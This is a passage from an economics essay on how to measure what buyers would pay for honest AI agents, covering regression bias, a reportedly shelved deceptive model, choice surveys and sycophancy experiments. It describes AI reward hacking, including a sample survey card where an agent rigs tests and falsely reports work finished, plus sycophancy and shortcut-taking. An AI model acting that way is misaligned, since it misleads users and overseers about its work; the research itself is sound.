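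A regression that holds the index constant would therefore compare this improved model with one that gets 2.8 more points from the rest of the index. If buyers pay 3% more for each of those points, the regression will understate what they pay for the improvement by about 8% of the price. A researcher could avoid this by removing the honesty component from the index.

Controlling for capability is harder when honesty helps an agent do the work. An agent that recognises it has skipped half the files, and goes back to read them, will find more defects. Buyers may pay for that honesty because it improves the review. If the researcher controls for the number of defects found, the estimate will cover only the value of a truthful report on work of the same quality. Both this value and the total that includes the better review are useful, and the researcher has to decide which to estimate before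 choosing the controls.

### Models that never go on sale

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

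Decisions like this narrow the range of honesty among models on the market. If release standards halve the standard deviation of honesty, the standard error of c doubles for the same number of models.

Developers' decisions about which models to sell can create a false trade-off between honesty and capability. Suppose developers train four models, one for each combination of high or low capability and high or low honesty, so that the two qualities are uncorrelated. If they don't sell the model that is low on both, the correlation among the remaining three is −0.5. A researcher who looked only at the models on the market would conclude that making a model more honest makes it less capable.

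Controlling for capability keeps this from biasing c. But no control can show how much buyers would have paid to avoid GPT-6.1 Astra, because they never had the chance to refuse it.

### Two near-matches from November 2026

Three coding agents with almost the same score appear in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

| Model | Agent software | Coding score | Average cost per task |
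|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Antigravity CLI | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

A firm that knows these figures and still chooses Opus 5.5 must value whatever it prefers about Opus 5.5 and Claude Code at $5.75 a task or more. Honesty might account for all of that value or none of it. The firm might even think Opus 5.5 is less honest and choose it for other reasons. The comparison includes no honesty score for any of the three.

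The match is also unreliable. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had given Opus 5.5 a coding score of 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 59. By the time Neon came out, their scores were 58 and 55. Both had fallen by four points, so the test had probably changed rather than the models. Comparing Neon's November score with Opus 5.5's October score would have put Neon three points behind instead of one point ahead. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, and called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

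GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 nearly tie on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, but Fable 5.2 did better on tasks from Epoch's own work, which Epoch graded by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A researcher who relied on the index might attribute buyers' preference for Fable 5.2 to its honesty when they preferred it for its better work.

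The models that these two replaced also looked closer than they were. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). They were also the two leading models on an earlier round of Epoch's work tasks, where they averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Both had the same list price, so for a company that writes software, Fable 5.1 was the more capable model at that price, despite its lower overall score. Models therefore have to be matched on the work that the buyer does.

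Even on a single scale, measurement error limits how closely models can be matched. Zhu's capability estimates have a median standard error of 0.084 among the most capable fifth of models. If the errors are independent, the estimated difference between two such models has a standard error of about 0.12. With b at 0.50 per unit, two models that appear equally capable could easily differ in capability by enough to change their prices by 10%, which is as large as the honesty premium in the example.

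### Updates within one model line

The bias formula also applies when a researcher compares a model with its predecessor, but d then describes how changes in capability are related to changes in honesty.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus. Each new GPT and Gemini version was more accurate and took fewer shortcuts than the last, while Claude Opus 4.8 was less accurate and took more shortcuts than Opus 4.7. Because honesty and capability changed in the same direction each time, a change in price or use after an update could be due to either.

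Developers often change other things along with a model's honesty. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claims that Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and communicates more clearly. Anthropic also cut the list price by a fifth. If use of Fable rose afterwards, a researcher would have to account for all these changes before attributing any of the growth to honesty.

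The best update for this purpose would change only how truthfully an agent reports its work. A developer could release it to some customers before others and compare the two groups' use during the delay to see how customers responded. The developer would have to tell customers that the new version was more honest.

### The same open model from different hosts

Buyers' choices between hosts of the same open-weight model can show what they would pay for things such as speed and reliability, though not for honesty. A researcher could then subtract those amounts when comparing different models.

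*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this market in late 2025. Most hosts' list prices for popular models were within 5% of the official price, but speed, reliability and maximum request length varied much more. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, and others to nearly 5%.

Many buyers did care about these differences. The data came from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to different hosts, and 77% of its default routing settings prioritized performance over other goals such as cost. Yet hosts mostly charged similar prices. If hosts can charge so little extra for a quality as visible as speed, the lack of a premium for honesty is weak evidence that buyers do not want it. Several of the researchers work for the team behind AI Ping, which benefits when customers see large differences between hosts.

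Two hosts may also sell different versions of a model under the same name. A host can compress a model to save computing power, add its own safety instructions or train it further, and any of these could change how honest the model is. Buyers' choices between hosts would be strong evidence of what honesty is worth to them if they knew which version misreported more often, but they may not even know that a host has changed the model.

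### Training two versions of one model

A researcher can also create the missing comparison by training two versions of the same model to behave differently. In a study published in *Nature*, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with the original on questions about medicine, false information and conspiracy theories (Neuroscience News, *“Warm” AI Chatbots Are More Likely to Lie*).

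The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, but they did about as well on standard tests. A capability control based on those tests would count the two versions as equally capable, as a study of honesty needs. However, it would also miss the extra errors, so the price difference would reflect worse answers as well as sycophancy.

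People may like warmth for its own sake, so their choice between the warm version and the original would still reflect tone as well as accuracy. The researchers also trained colder versions, which were as accurate as the originals and could help to separate the value of tone from that of accuracy. Suppose users would pay $2 a month more for the original than for the cold version, and $0.50 more for the warm version than for the original. If the added warmth is worth $2 in each case, then the loss of accuracy and the extra sycophancy together reduce what users would pay for the warm version by $1.50 a month. That assumption may be wrong, because someone who dislikes a cold assistant may not want a very warm one either. Adding a version that is equally warm but trained to stay accurate would make the assumption unnecessary.

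Training for one trait often changes others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained further with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Because the two models may also differ in reasoning ability, comparing them is not a fair test of what buyers would pay to avoid exploits.

Instructions are an easier way to make a pair. Ren, Zhai and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts and let them decline questions they could not answer rigorously. With the strictest instruction, the share of answers with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the questions. Their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Much of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, but the share of questions answered correctly without shortcuts also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The more honest version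 was therefore slightly less capable, but the benchmark made it look much less capable. Buyers who saw only the benchmark scores might pay less for it even if they valued honesty.

### Putting limits on the answer

When no model is both as capable as another and more honest, a researcher can still work out how large or small the premium could be. Suppose a regression that controls for benchmark scores estimates c at 0.30, but the benchmarks miss some capability that buyers pay for. The researcher thinks that one standard deviation of this missing capability adds between 0.20 and 0.50 to the log of price. A model that is one standard deviation more honest might have anywhere from 0.20 standard deviations less of the missing capability to 0.40 more.

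The bias, b × d, is then between 0.50 × −0.20 = −0.10 and 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Subtracting it from the estimate puts the true c between 0.10 and 0.40, a premium of 11% to 49%. If the researcher could rule out negative values of d, the upper limit on c would fall to 0.30, a premium of 35%.

These limits do not include statistical error. With a standard error of 0.11, the full range would run from about −0.12 to 0.62. To show that the premium is positive, the researcher would need more models or better honesty scores, as well as less uncertainty about missing capability.

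The researcher can also calculate how strongly the missing capability would have to be related to honesty to explain the whole estimate. If b is 0.50, d would have to be 0.60. That seems unlikely if a standard deviation of honesty goes with only 0.20 standard deviations of the capability that benchmarks do measure.

The economist Emily Oster proposed a more formal version in 2019, which uses the change in an estimate when the researcher adds controls. Suppose that adding benchmark scores lowers c from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises the share of price variation that the regression explains from 10% to 50%. A perfect measure of capability might explain 70%. If the missing capability is related to honesty in the same way as the measured part, the true c is approximately

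0.30 − (0.40 − 0.30) × (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.25.

The calculation is reliable only if the capabilities that benchmarks miss resemble the ones they measure. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 nearly tied on Epoch's index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so unmeasured capabilities can favour one developer even when the measured ones do not.

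## Choice surveys that put a price on accuracy and honesty

If no two models on sale are equally capable but differ in honesty, a researcher can describe an imaginary pair that does and ask people which they would buy, a method called a choice experiment or conjoint study. Each respondent sees a series of cards, each describing two or three imaginary products by a few features and a price, and picks one, or none if the card allows it. The researcher varies the features and prices at random, so an honest product is as likely to be weak as strong, and as likely to be cheap as expensive. Surveying more people makes the estimates more precise, even if developers sell only a few models.

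Researchers have used choice surveys to put prices on AI's accuracy, privacy and lack of sponsored answers, but none appears to have published one with honesty, hallucination or reward hacking as a feature. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) notes that many groups studying how people use computers do not yet use the method by default, which may be part of the reason. The existing surveys still show how the method works and what could go wrong if someone simply added the word "honest" to a card.

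### Turning choices into money

The analysis usually starts from the same logit model that economists apply to market shares. The utility of a product on a card could be

V = β₁ × honesty + β₂ × capability + β₃ × price,

where β₃ is negative because people dislike paying. If honesty rises by one unit and the price rises by p, the buyer is exactly as well off as before when β₁ + β₃ × p = 0. Solving for p gives

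willingness to pay = β₁ / (−β₃),

the coefficient on the feature divided by minus the coefficient on price.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, ran a choice survey of 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, a province in northern China. Each woman chose seven times between two imaginary health chatbots, with the option of picking neither. Each chatbot had a response accuracy between 60% and 100%, a price between 0 and 20 yuan a month, and four other features, such as how easy its answers were to understand.

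The coefficient was 0.940 for 100% accuracy rather than 60%, and −0.095 for each yuan of the monthly price. The women would therefore pay 0.940 / 0.095 = 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) more a month for the more accurate chatbot. The model predicts that, among those who chose either chatbot, 72% would choose the more accurate one at equal prices, and half would if it cost 9.9 yuan more.

| Accuracy on the card | Coefficient | Extra payment per month, compared with 60% |
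|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.561 | 5.9 yuan |
| 80% | 0.511 | 5.4 yuan |
| 90% | 0.637 | 6.7 yuan |
| 100% | 0.940 | 9.9 yuan |

The women valued the first ten points of accuracy at 5.9 yuan, the next twenty at less than 1 yuan and the last ten at about 3 yuan. The estimates are imprecise, so the true pattern may be smoother. But respondents may also have sorted the numbers roughly into bad, acceptable and perfect. In a survey about honesty, people could similarly offer to pay much more for an agent that "never" hides a failure, which no developer can promise.

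The confidence interval for the 9.9 yuan estimate for accuracy seems to be wrong. The abstract and the results table give it as 6.843 to 12.292 yuan, but the table lists the same interval for "very easy to understand", whose estimate of 9.567 is its midpoint. The standard errors of the two coefficients behind the estimate imply an interval of roughly 6.3 to 13.5 yuan for accuracy, ignoring any correlation between them. That interval is still entirely above zero, so it supports the conclusion that the women would pay something for accuracy.

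The relative importance of cost changes more. Wang and colleagues put it at only 2.5%, but they measured the effect of a single yuan, while they measured accuracy over its whole range. Over the full 20-yuan range, the effect of cost is 0.095 × 20 = 1.9, about twice that of accuracy, and its relative importance rises to 34%, the highest of the six features.

The sample was also unusual. Gynaecologists recruited their own patients between December 2022 and February 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, so most of the women probably had little experience with the kind of product they were choosing.

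### What people say they would pay for accurate AI

The Hebei study is one of 27 that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*. Across 30 applications, such as breast cancer screening or a mental health app, effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17. In the studies that put a monetary value on diagnostic accuracy, people would pay between $0.08 and $0.26 for each extra percentage point.

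That range leaves out some lower values because the review's table of payments lists only the highest- and lowest-valued features in each study. In Hebei, the highest-valued feature was practical information, and the figure for accuracy comes to about $0.035 a month per percentage point. Some studies priced a visit rather than a month, so the amounts are not directly comparable.

The 27 studies used 163 features in total. The review sorts these into categories such as privacy, explainability and safety, but has none for honesty. Its table shows that people in an Australian survey on radiation therapy would pay $79 for AI that assists clinicians instead of working autonomously. The review reports this as the most people would pay to reduce "decision uncertainty", which sounds close to honesty. Some respondents may have wanted a clinician to catch the AI's mistakes, but the price also covers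 everything else they liked about human oversight.

Zhang and colleagues warn that a feature's measured importance depends on how widely the survey varies it. In one study they discuss, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while waiting times for a diagnosis were only 0, 15 or 30 minutes. Accuracy would probably have mattered less if the options had been 88% and 92%. An honesty survey should therefore use the range that buyers face, and report the value of a specific improvement instead of a ranking of features.

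### Sponsored answers, privacy and trust

Zou's June 2026 survey of American AI users included a choice experiment that comes closer to measuring how much users value honesty. Six times, each person chose between two AI assistant plans or took neither. The plans differed in price and in three other respects.

| Feature of the plan | Worth per month |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the user's conversations | $11.20 |
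| No sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| No use of conversations to train the model | $2.97 |

Sponsored content is the feature most closely related to honesty. A sponsored answer can be true and clearly labelled, but a developer paid for recommendations has a reason to make its assistant recommend things it otherwise would not, so some of the $6.46 may be payment for advice that serves the user.

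The amount people would pay to avoid sponsored answers may equally be payment for fewer advertisements. It hardly changed with the sensitivity of the task, whereas people would pay $15.24 to avoid human review when the task was highly sensitive and $9.45 when it was not. If respondents had mainly feared distorted advice, they would probably have paid more to avoid sponsored answers on a medical question than on a recipe.

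People's past purchases differed from what they said they would pay. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The other 82% may still have valued privacy, since about 60% of users did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. The gap between survey answers and purchases could be larger for honesty, which is even harder to observe.

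Zou estimated the three values only from choices in which people picked one of the plans, excluding those in which they chose neither. That would be a serious omission in a survey about honesty if distrust mainly stops people from buying at all. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of pattern among 289 American adults. Each person considered nine tasks that an AI agent might do, such as booking travel or managing money, and typed in the most they would pay for each.

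Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of paying anything by 1.45 for a one-time service and 1.52 for a subscription. About 70% of the answers for a subscription were above zero, and multiplying those odds by 1.52 would raise the share to about 78%. But among people who would pay something, trust did not significantly predict how much.

Trust may therefore be more like a condition of purchase than a feature that people pay more for as it increases. The amounts may also have been too erratic to show a relationship. The median for a subscription was $5 a month, but one person offered $5,000, and the highest one-time payment was $200,000. People find it hard to name a price from scratch, which is a good reason to use choice cards. Trust is also broader than honesty, although one participant asked for an agent that would cancel a subscription and then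 show proof that it had done so, which is very close to honesty.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems that each followed four ethical principles from a list of eleven, which did not include honesty. Each person made eleven choices about a medical diagnosis, a bank loan or a course of study. Respondents valued privacy most, followed by fairness, transparency and trust.

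The cards had no prices, so the answers cannot show what anyone would pay. The average effects were modest. Solidarity and sustainability were the least popular principles, and replacing solidarity with privacy would raise the chance of choosing a system from 50% to about 56%. Respondents also differed widely. Carroll and colleagues' model sorted them into four groups, and the largest, at 47%, responded to hardly any of the principles except responsibility. The paper calls this group ethically disengaged, but people who clicked without reading would give much the same answers. A survey about honesty could help to tell the two apart by including a few cards on which one agent is plainly better and no more expensive.

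Surveys about honesty would also benefit from sorting respondents into groups, because the average alone would hide how much more honesty is worth to firms that let agents work unattended.

Two larger surveys cover general-purpose assistants. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026) surveyed 1,989 Americans about assistants for purposes ranging from administrative work to romance. Purpose affected interest most, but price, privacy and personalisation also mattered. Lee and Yang (2025) registered *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a study in which about 5,000 American adults would each make ten choices among assistants that differ in provider, performance, access and monthly fee. They planned to collect the answers between January and April 2026 but do not appear to have published results. Adding honesty as an attribute in a survey of this size would cost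 little and could reveal more about what users would pay for it than another regression on list prices.

### What respondents believe about the card

Survey respondents will normally accept a statement that an agent admits every failure, but buyers may not believe the same claim on a developer's website. A choice experiment therefore gives an estimate closer to the informed figure of $200 a month in the first example than to the $40. That estimate is useful for judging whether better information about honesty would change what people buy, but it is a poor forecast of what a developer could charge now.

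People's beliefs about a tool can raise or lower what they will pay for it. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people would pay more for an AI tool to help them detect machine-written news than for help from other people, although the tool was no more useful.

A researcher can measure how much it matters whether people believe an agent's record by varying who reports it. Half the cards could attribute the record to an independent auditor and half to the agent's developer. If people would pay $60 a month for a good record reported by the auditor and $15 for the same record reported by the developer, the audit would let the developer charge roughly $45 a month more.

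The word "honest" causes another problem, because few people want to tell a researcher that they don't care about honesty. Concern for social approval can also lower stated demand, as Ash and colleagues' results suggest. Their respondents thought other people were more interested in the assistants than they were themselves, and the gap was largest for the uses that attracted least interest. This pattern would be expected if some people were embarrassed to admit an interest in AI romance. Embarrassment about not valuing honesty would probably inflate stated demand instead. Describing what the agent does, without calling it honest or dishonest, should reduce this bias. Researchers can also ask what a colleague would choose, since people have less reason to make someone else look good.

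Most of the available prices are for accuracy rather than honesty. A chatbot that is right 100% of the time has no errors to admit, so the 9.9 yuan from Hebei does not measure what the women would have paid for one that was right 80% of the time and flagged its doubtful answers. To measure that, a survey has to list two things separately on the card: how often the AI succeeds and what it tells the user when it fails. If the card lists only honesty, respondents may assume that the honest agent is also better at the work, and the survey will have the same problem as the market data.

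Honesty about failures is worth more when an agent fails more often. A model that only adds the value of honesty to the value of capability leaves out this interaction. The researcher should include a term for the product of honesty and capability, or describe honesty directly as the number of hidden failures.

### How far hypothetical answers overstate payment

People tend to overstate what they would pay when no real money is at stake. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments and found that hypothetical valuations were about 3 times real ones on average. James Murphy and colleagues examined 28 studies in 2005 and found a median ratio of 1.35, with a few ratios far higher. A 2020 analysis of 77 studies by Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt put the average overstatement at 21%.

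Applying these ratios to Zou's $6.46 for answers without sponsored content gives estimated real payments of about $2.15, $4.79 and $5.34. Any of these estimates may be too high or too low, because the ratios mostly come from whole products rather than single features. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that indirect methods, which include choice experiments, overstated payment more than direct questions did, contrary to what many marketing researchers had assumed.

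If respondents give prices half as much weight as they would in a shop, β₃ in the formula is half its true size and every feature appears to be worth twice as much. The ratio between features would still be correct, so a survey could reliably show that people value an honest agent twice as highly as a faster one even if both dollar amounts were too high. But the ratio would be wrong if respondents also exaggerated their concern for honesty.

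There is some evidence that choice experiments predict behaviour well. A review by Zhang and colleagues cites work in which such experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. But predicting whether someone will accept a treatment or a product is easier than predicting how much they would pay for one of its features. Every study in the review also used hypothetical choices.

Researchers can reduce the bias by giving the answers real consequences. Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty tested this in a Chinese restaurant in a 2005 study. Some diners made hypothetical choices among set meals, while others knew they would receive and pay for one of the meals they chose. The diners then picked a meal from a longer menu. The survey with real consequences correctly predicted their first choice 48% of the time, compared with 26% for the hypothetical survey.

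An AI survey could give each respondent $150 and draw one card at random at the end. The respondent would receive a month's use of whichever agent they had chosen on that card and keep the rest of the money. But the researcher would need a real agent to match every card, and the difficulty of getting such agents is the reason for using a survey.

In 2007, Ding published a way around this that needs only one real product. The researcher uses a person's answers to all the cards to calculate what they would pay for that product, then draws a price at random. Suppose the answers imply that someone values a real, unusually honest agent at $70 a month. They buy it at the random price if that price is $50, and keep their money if it is $90. Because their answers never affect the price, they gain nothing by exaggerating or understating. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar rule for bids on AI subscriptions.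 The honest agent could be a retrained or differently instructed version of an existing model, as long as its description on the cards is true.

Real consequences can change what people want as well as how much they will pay. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could see an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Those who also saw explanations revealing that the AI penalised female or non-white borrowers overrode its recommendations more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

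A contractor who gets paid when the tests pass might similarly choose the honest agent in a survey and avoid it at work. Real incentives also don't guarantee that people understand a feature. In a second experiment, Chan's participants undervalued explanations even when these would have improved their decisions. So while people may say in a survey that they would pay a lot for honesty because they want to approve of it, they may also pay little in practice because they don't see what it is worth.

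### A card that describes reward hacking

Few buyers know the term "reward hacking", and those who do may disagree about what it covers. A good card describes how often something happens and what it costs the buyer. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) took this approach with hiring software, which its cards described with phrases such as "Wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants". A card for people who choose coding agents could look like this:

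| For every 100 coding tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished correctly | 95 | 95 |
| Not finished correctly | 5 | 5 |
| What the agent does about those 5 | Leaves the tests alone and tells you that the work is unfinished | Changes the tests so that the faulty code passes, and tells you that the work is finished |
| What happens next | You know about all 5 straight away | You discover each fault about a week later and spend an extra 40 minutes tracing it |
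| Who measured this | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |
| Price per month | $120 | $20 |

*Which would you choose for your team: Agent A, Agent B or neither?*

For a team that does 100 tasks a month and values its developers' time at $60 an hour, Agent A is worth $200 a month more, as in the first example, so a well-informed team should pay the extra $100. One answer shows only whether the respondent values the difference at more or less than $100, so the price gap has to vary from card to card and sometimes exceed $200.

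Other cards would vary the number of tasks finished, the number of rigged tests, the time lost and the auditor. The researcher would have to exclude impossible combinations, such as an agent that fails on five tasks and hides ten failures. Some cards should include an agent that changes the tests and admits it. Choices between this agent and Agent B would show what people would pay for a truthful report, and choices between it and Agent A would show what they would pay for an agent that leaves the tests alone.

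Wang and colleagues set the number of respondents with a rule of thumb, which multiplies 500 by the largest number of levels of any feature, then divides by the number of cards per person times the number of products per card. With four levels, eight cards and two agents per card, that is 500 × 4 / (8 × 2) = 125 people. A researcher who wanted separate estimates for firms that let agents work unattended and firms that check everything would need about 125 respondents from each group.

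The amount people would pay should also rise with the number of hidden failures they would avoid. If they would pay $90 a month to avoid one and $100 to avoid five, they may be expressing approval of honesty in general. But the small difference could also be reasonable, because a team that knows its agent sometimes rigs tests might feel it has to check all 100 tasks, however rare the cheating is. Asking respondents how much of each agent's work they would check would help separate these explanations.

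## Experiments that vary how much an AI agrees with its user

In an experiment, participants can use a real assistant instead of just reading about an imaginary one, as they would in a choice survey. Researchers can make two versions of one model, like the retrained warm and cold ones, and randomly assign participants to them. The versions have roughly the same knowledge and no brand name, so if people clearly prefer one, its behavior is probably the reason.

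Most of these experiments vary sycophancy, which a few lines of instructions can change a great deal. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested what each version knew, then how well it stuck to the truth when a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer.

| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure from the user |
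|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default, with no special instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Told to be supportive and criticise gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Told to agree even at the expense of accuracy | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The four versions are about equally capable, but a user can talk some of them out of a correct answer much more easily than others. This is close to the comparison that market data lack.

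An instruction to agree, like training for warmth, can change several behaviors at once. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers have used "sycophancy" for agreeing with false claims, for excessive praise and for withholding criticism. An AI instructed to agree may do all three.

### People like an assistant that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their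 actions.

Participants who got approving replies rated the quality of the replies 9% to 15% higher, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions about 13% higher. They also became more certain that they had been right. In the experiments with imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person, and 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. Fewer apologies also harm the other person in the dispute, so the amount a user would pay for approval can be more than its value to everyone involved.

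In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants each discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, for three turns per version. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. Judging from the reported test statistic, it got more than twice as many votes as either alternative.

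People who chose the agreeable version tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging version more often said it was the most objective. So people differ in what they want from an assistant, and the 45% who chose one of the other two versions might buy a franker product.

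In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to one of the three versions of the assistant for twelve conversations over three weeks, with a control group that used none. Participants consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful and felt better after using it. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Subscribers would probably not attribute this difference to the assistant, so it would not reduce what they were willing to pay.

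About 16% of the people with an assistant did not complete all twelve conversations, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions. Because the researchers paid participants a bonus for finishing, this is weak evidence that customers would keep using a franker assistant.

Naveed and Fain found a similar preference when 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Each person used one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the version that put accuracy first scored 0.64 points lower than the default for satisfaction, 0.52 lower for trust and 0.78 lower for respect. Another 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts, as graded by an AI, did not differ significantly between versions.

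Naveed and Fain call the difference between reliability and ratings an accuracy-approval gap, but they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The raters discussed questions with no agreed answer, and they never saw a version abandon a correct answer. Someone can dislike an assistant that argues about the working week without wanting it to lie about facts. The less popular version may also have expressed disagreement more coldly.

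In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne reports that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is trying to separate these explanations. The group separately varies how far an answer moves from the facts towards the user's belief and how much it flatters and reassures the user. For example, if a user thinks their house is worth $400,000 and the evidence points to $350,000, one answer could kindly give $350,000 and another could give $380,000 without praise. The group has not yet reported how people respond.

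### More agreement than usual did not raise demand

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no demand for extra sycophancy in a study of 1,510 people in the United States. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest in shares, how much tax someone owed, and how much money to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision, and for about two-thirds of the decisions they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

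One version of the chatbot had instructions to resemble ordinary ChatGPT. The other had the same instructions plus one to help participants feel confident about the way they were leaning. The added instruction raised the share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann also randomly varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

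After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one or a different one for a later task. On average, 65% wanted the same one.

| Change to the chatbot | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Enjoyment (1 to 5) | Share who wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophantic instructions | −0.06 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.6 points |

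The 1.5-point fall is only weak evidence that extra sycophancy puts people off, since it is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. Its 95% interval runs from about −3.1 to +0.1 points. The upper end is more informative, because it means the extra sycophancy probably didn't raise demand by any amount a developer would notice.

These figures could be converted to dollars if someone measured how much more people would pay for the newer model. For example, if people would pay $4 a month more for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o, and demand changed in proportion to value, the extra sycophancy would reduce the chatbot's value by $4 × 1.5 / 5.6, or about $1.07 a month.

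Part of that loss might be due to worse information rather than flattery. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer objective facts, and it gave the right answer less often in tasks that had one. Users would still have a reason to pay for a less sycophantic assistant, but they would be paying for better answers rather than for frankness itself.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic chatbot. Models have not become more sycophantic since 2024. The researchers suggest that developers may already supply about as much validation as users want.

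Users may also have learned to discount some of the flattery. The ordinary chatbot favoured each user's leaning, yet it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which people expect the slant and correct for it. A buyer who can make this correction has less reason to pay for an assistant with no slant. Users can't correct in the same way for a coding agent that reports "all tests passed" whether or not they passed, because the true and false reports are identical.

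### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different levels of sycophancy. In their live experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that disapproved of users' actions with one that endorsed them about as often as leading commercial models do, which is sycophantic by human standards. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the ordinary level for an AI with greater sycophancy.

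| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Effect of more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproves of the user's actions | Approves about as often as leading models | Higher intention to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, or challenges the user | Told to affirm the user's views | 54.6% chose it from three |
| Naveed and Fain | Told to put accuracy first | Default | Satisfaction 0.64 points higher |
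| Naveed and Fain | Default | Told to support or agree | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to ordinary ChatGPT | Told to build confidence in the user's leaning | Demand 1.5 points lower |

User satisfaction seems to rise as an assistant becomes more agreeable, up to about the level of current models, and then to level off or fall. We would expect this pattern if developers train their models on users' ratings. Only Naveed and Fain covered the whole range in one study, and with about 50 people per version they could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

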